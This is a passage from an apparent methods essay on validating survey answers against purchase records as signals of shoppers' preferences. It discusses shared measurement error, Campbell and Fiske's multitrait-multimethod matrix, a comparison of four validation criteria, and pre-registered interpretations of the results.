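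With three measures, the formula always ranks the two signals by how closely they agree with the criterion. It can correct estimates of their accuracy, but it can't reverse a ranking produced by a biased criterion. This qualifies the finding of a simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, that wrongly assuming independent errors biases the estimates but is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

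Errors shared by two measures can also make a good third measure look bad. Walter and Irwig analysed three radiologists' readings of 1,692 chest X-rays from men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. They estimated that one radiologist missed 36% of abnormal cases and the others missed 24% and 25%. The first radiologist may have been less accurate, but the data could also be explained by the other two tending to make the same mistakes.

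Adding more measures helps researchers detect errors that the measures share. Four measures give 15 independent proportions and only nine unknowns, so a researcher can test whether the data are consistent with independent errors, although Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss real problems. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends specifying in advance which measures are likely to share errors, based on how the measures work.

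For shoppers, the survey, reflection and regret probably share errors because they all rely on what people say about themselves, and the receipts and new orders probably share errors because both depend on habit. In that case, researchers can trust only agreement between a verbal measure and a purchase. But an average product of 0.42 could mean that the verbal measure scores 0.6 and the purchase 0.7, or the reverse. Adding more verbal measures and more purchases would not show which kind is more accurate.

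To decide between the two signals, the researcher needs a measure that shares errors with neither behaviour nor stated preferences, or an estimate of how large the shared errors are. The order shoppers place after three months of randomly preselected packs comes closest to being such a measure, because half of them will have a recent habit that differs from their old one. But that order is still a purchase, so it could share other errors with the old receipts.

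### Testing for shared error with an unrelated want

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) offers a way to estimate the size of shared errors. It distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from convergent validity, which is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. For example, a shopper's receipts show reliability if they match across two months, and are evidence of convergent validity if they match what the shopper endorses after reflection.

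Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant validity, meaning that a measure should not agree too closely with measures of something else. In one data set they discuss, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child much more than courtesy itself.

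The shopper study could measure a second want in the same ways, such as wanting bread with less salt. People may feel some pressure to say they ought to eat less salt, but there is no obvious reason why people who want less salt would care more about hens. If the two wants are unrelated, survey answers about hens should not predict what people endorse about salt after reflection, and any link between them would be a sign of a shared error.

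Suppose shoppers are evenly split between the options on both topics, and the average product of survey answers about hens and reflective answers about salt is 0.15. If the shared error is equally large when both answers are about hens, the researcher can subtract 0.15 from the inflated figure of 0.45 for survey and reflective answers. This restores the correct value of 0.30 and the correct ranking. The researcher should make the same correction for receipts and new orders.

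The correction assumes that the two wants are unrelated, which is doubtful if some people are more conscientious shoppers in general. Using several unrelated topics would show how much the result depends on the choice of salt. Unstable answers also weaken every correlation, possibly some more than others. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* updates Campbell and Fiske's method partly to deal with this, by comparing correlations after correcting them for measurement error.

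Campbell and Fiske add that whether something is an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A tendency to give socially approved answers, for example, is an error in one test and what another is designed to measure. If a shopper would, after reflection, still want to be someone who gives the respectable answer, subtracting that tendency removes part of what they want from the measurement.

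### The four criteria side by side

| Criterion | Type of circularity | Likely tilt | Cost | Time needed | Best use | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later regret | Mildly definitional; same-source if the wording resembles a moral survey or counts returns | Guilt favours the survey; uncorrected ignorance favours the receipts | Low to moderate | Weeks to months | Choices with quick, visible results | Randomise the original choice |
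| Endorsement after reflection | Strongly definitional; partly same-source with the survey | Survey | Moderate | Several sessions | Conflicts that shoppers can see and resolve | Make both signals equally easy to revise and include reversed principles |
| Shift in a deliberative poll | Partly definitional | Probably the survey, because people must defend their views to others | High | A weekend, plus follow-up | Setting a default for a group | Use a control group and vary the host |
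| Informed choice | Strongly definitional; same-source with the receipts | Receipts | Low | Minutes, plus delivery | Mistakes about labels, prices or farming methods | Check understanding and compare with uninformed orders |

A study with a small budget should combine informed choice with endorsement after reflection, because both are fairly quick and are probably biased in opposite directions. Combining reflection with a deliberative poll would cost more, and both criteria may favour the survey.

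### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

Before seeing the data, the researcher should publish how they would interpret each main pattern of results. Otherwise, they could easily decide afterwards that the most important criterion is the one that supports the signal they favour.

| Result in conflicts | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Every criterion favours the survey, including private, informed orders | Give the survey more weight; the orders are the strongest evidence because they should tilt the other way |
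| Every criterion favours the receipts, including reflection after the moral introduction | Give the receipts more weight; here reflection is the strongest evidence |
| Informed orders favour the receipts, while reflection favours the survey | The winner depends on the criterion, so declare no overall winner |
| Informed orders favour the survey, while reflection favours the receipts | The expected tilts don't explain the result; look for pressure to please the researcher or careless survey answers |
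| The survey wins at first but not three months later | The introduction or the setting probably had a temporary effect |
| Every criterion gives a narrow range around 50% | The signals are about equally good in these conflicts |

A result near 50% is evidence of a tie only in a large enough study. With 398 independent conflicts, an observed 50% still has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

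If different criteria favour different signals, the researcher should not average the criteria or choose the signal that most of them favour. Regret, reflection and deliberation all rely on what people say, and only informed choice relies on a purchase, so a count would probably favour the survey three to one. Adding three more criteria based on purchases could reverse the result without anyone learning more about what shoppers want.

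The researcher can instead look at why each conflict arose. If shoppers follow their survey answers under both criteria once they learn they had misread a label, an app could safely correct the mistake. If they already knew the facts and the criteria still give different results, the app shouldn't infer a preference from either signal. It should show them the price of each pack, ask which one they want as their regular order and make the order easy to change.
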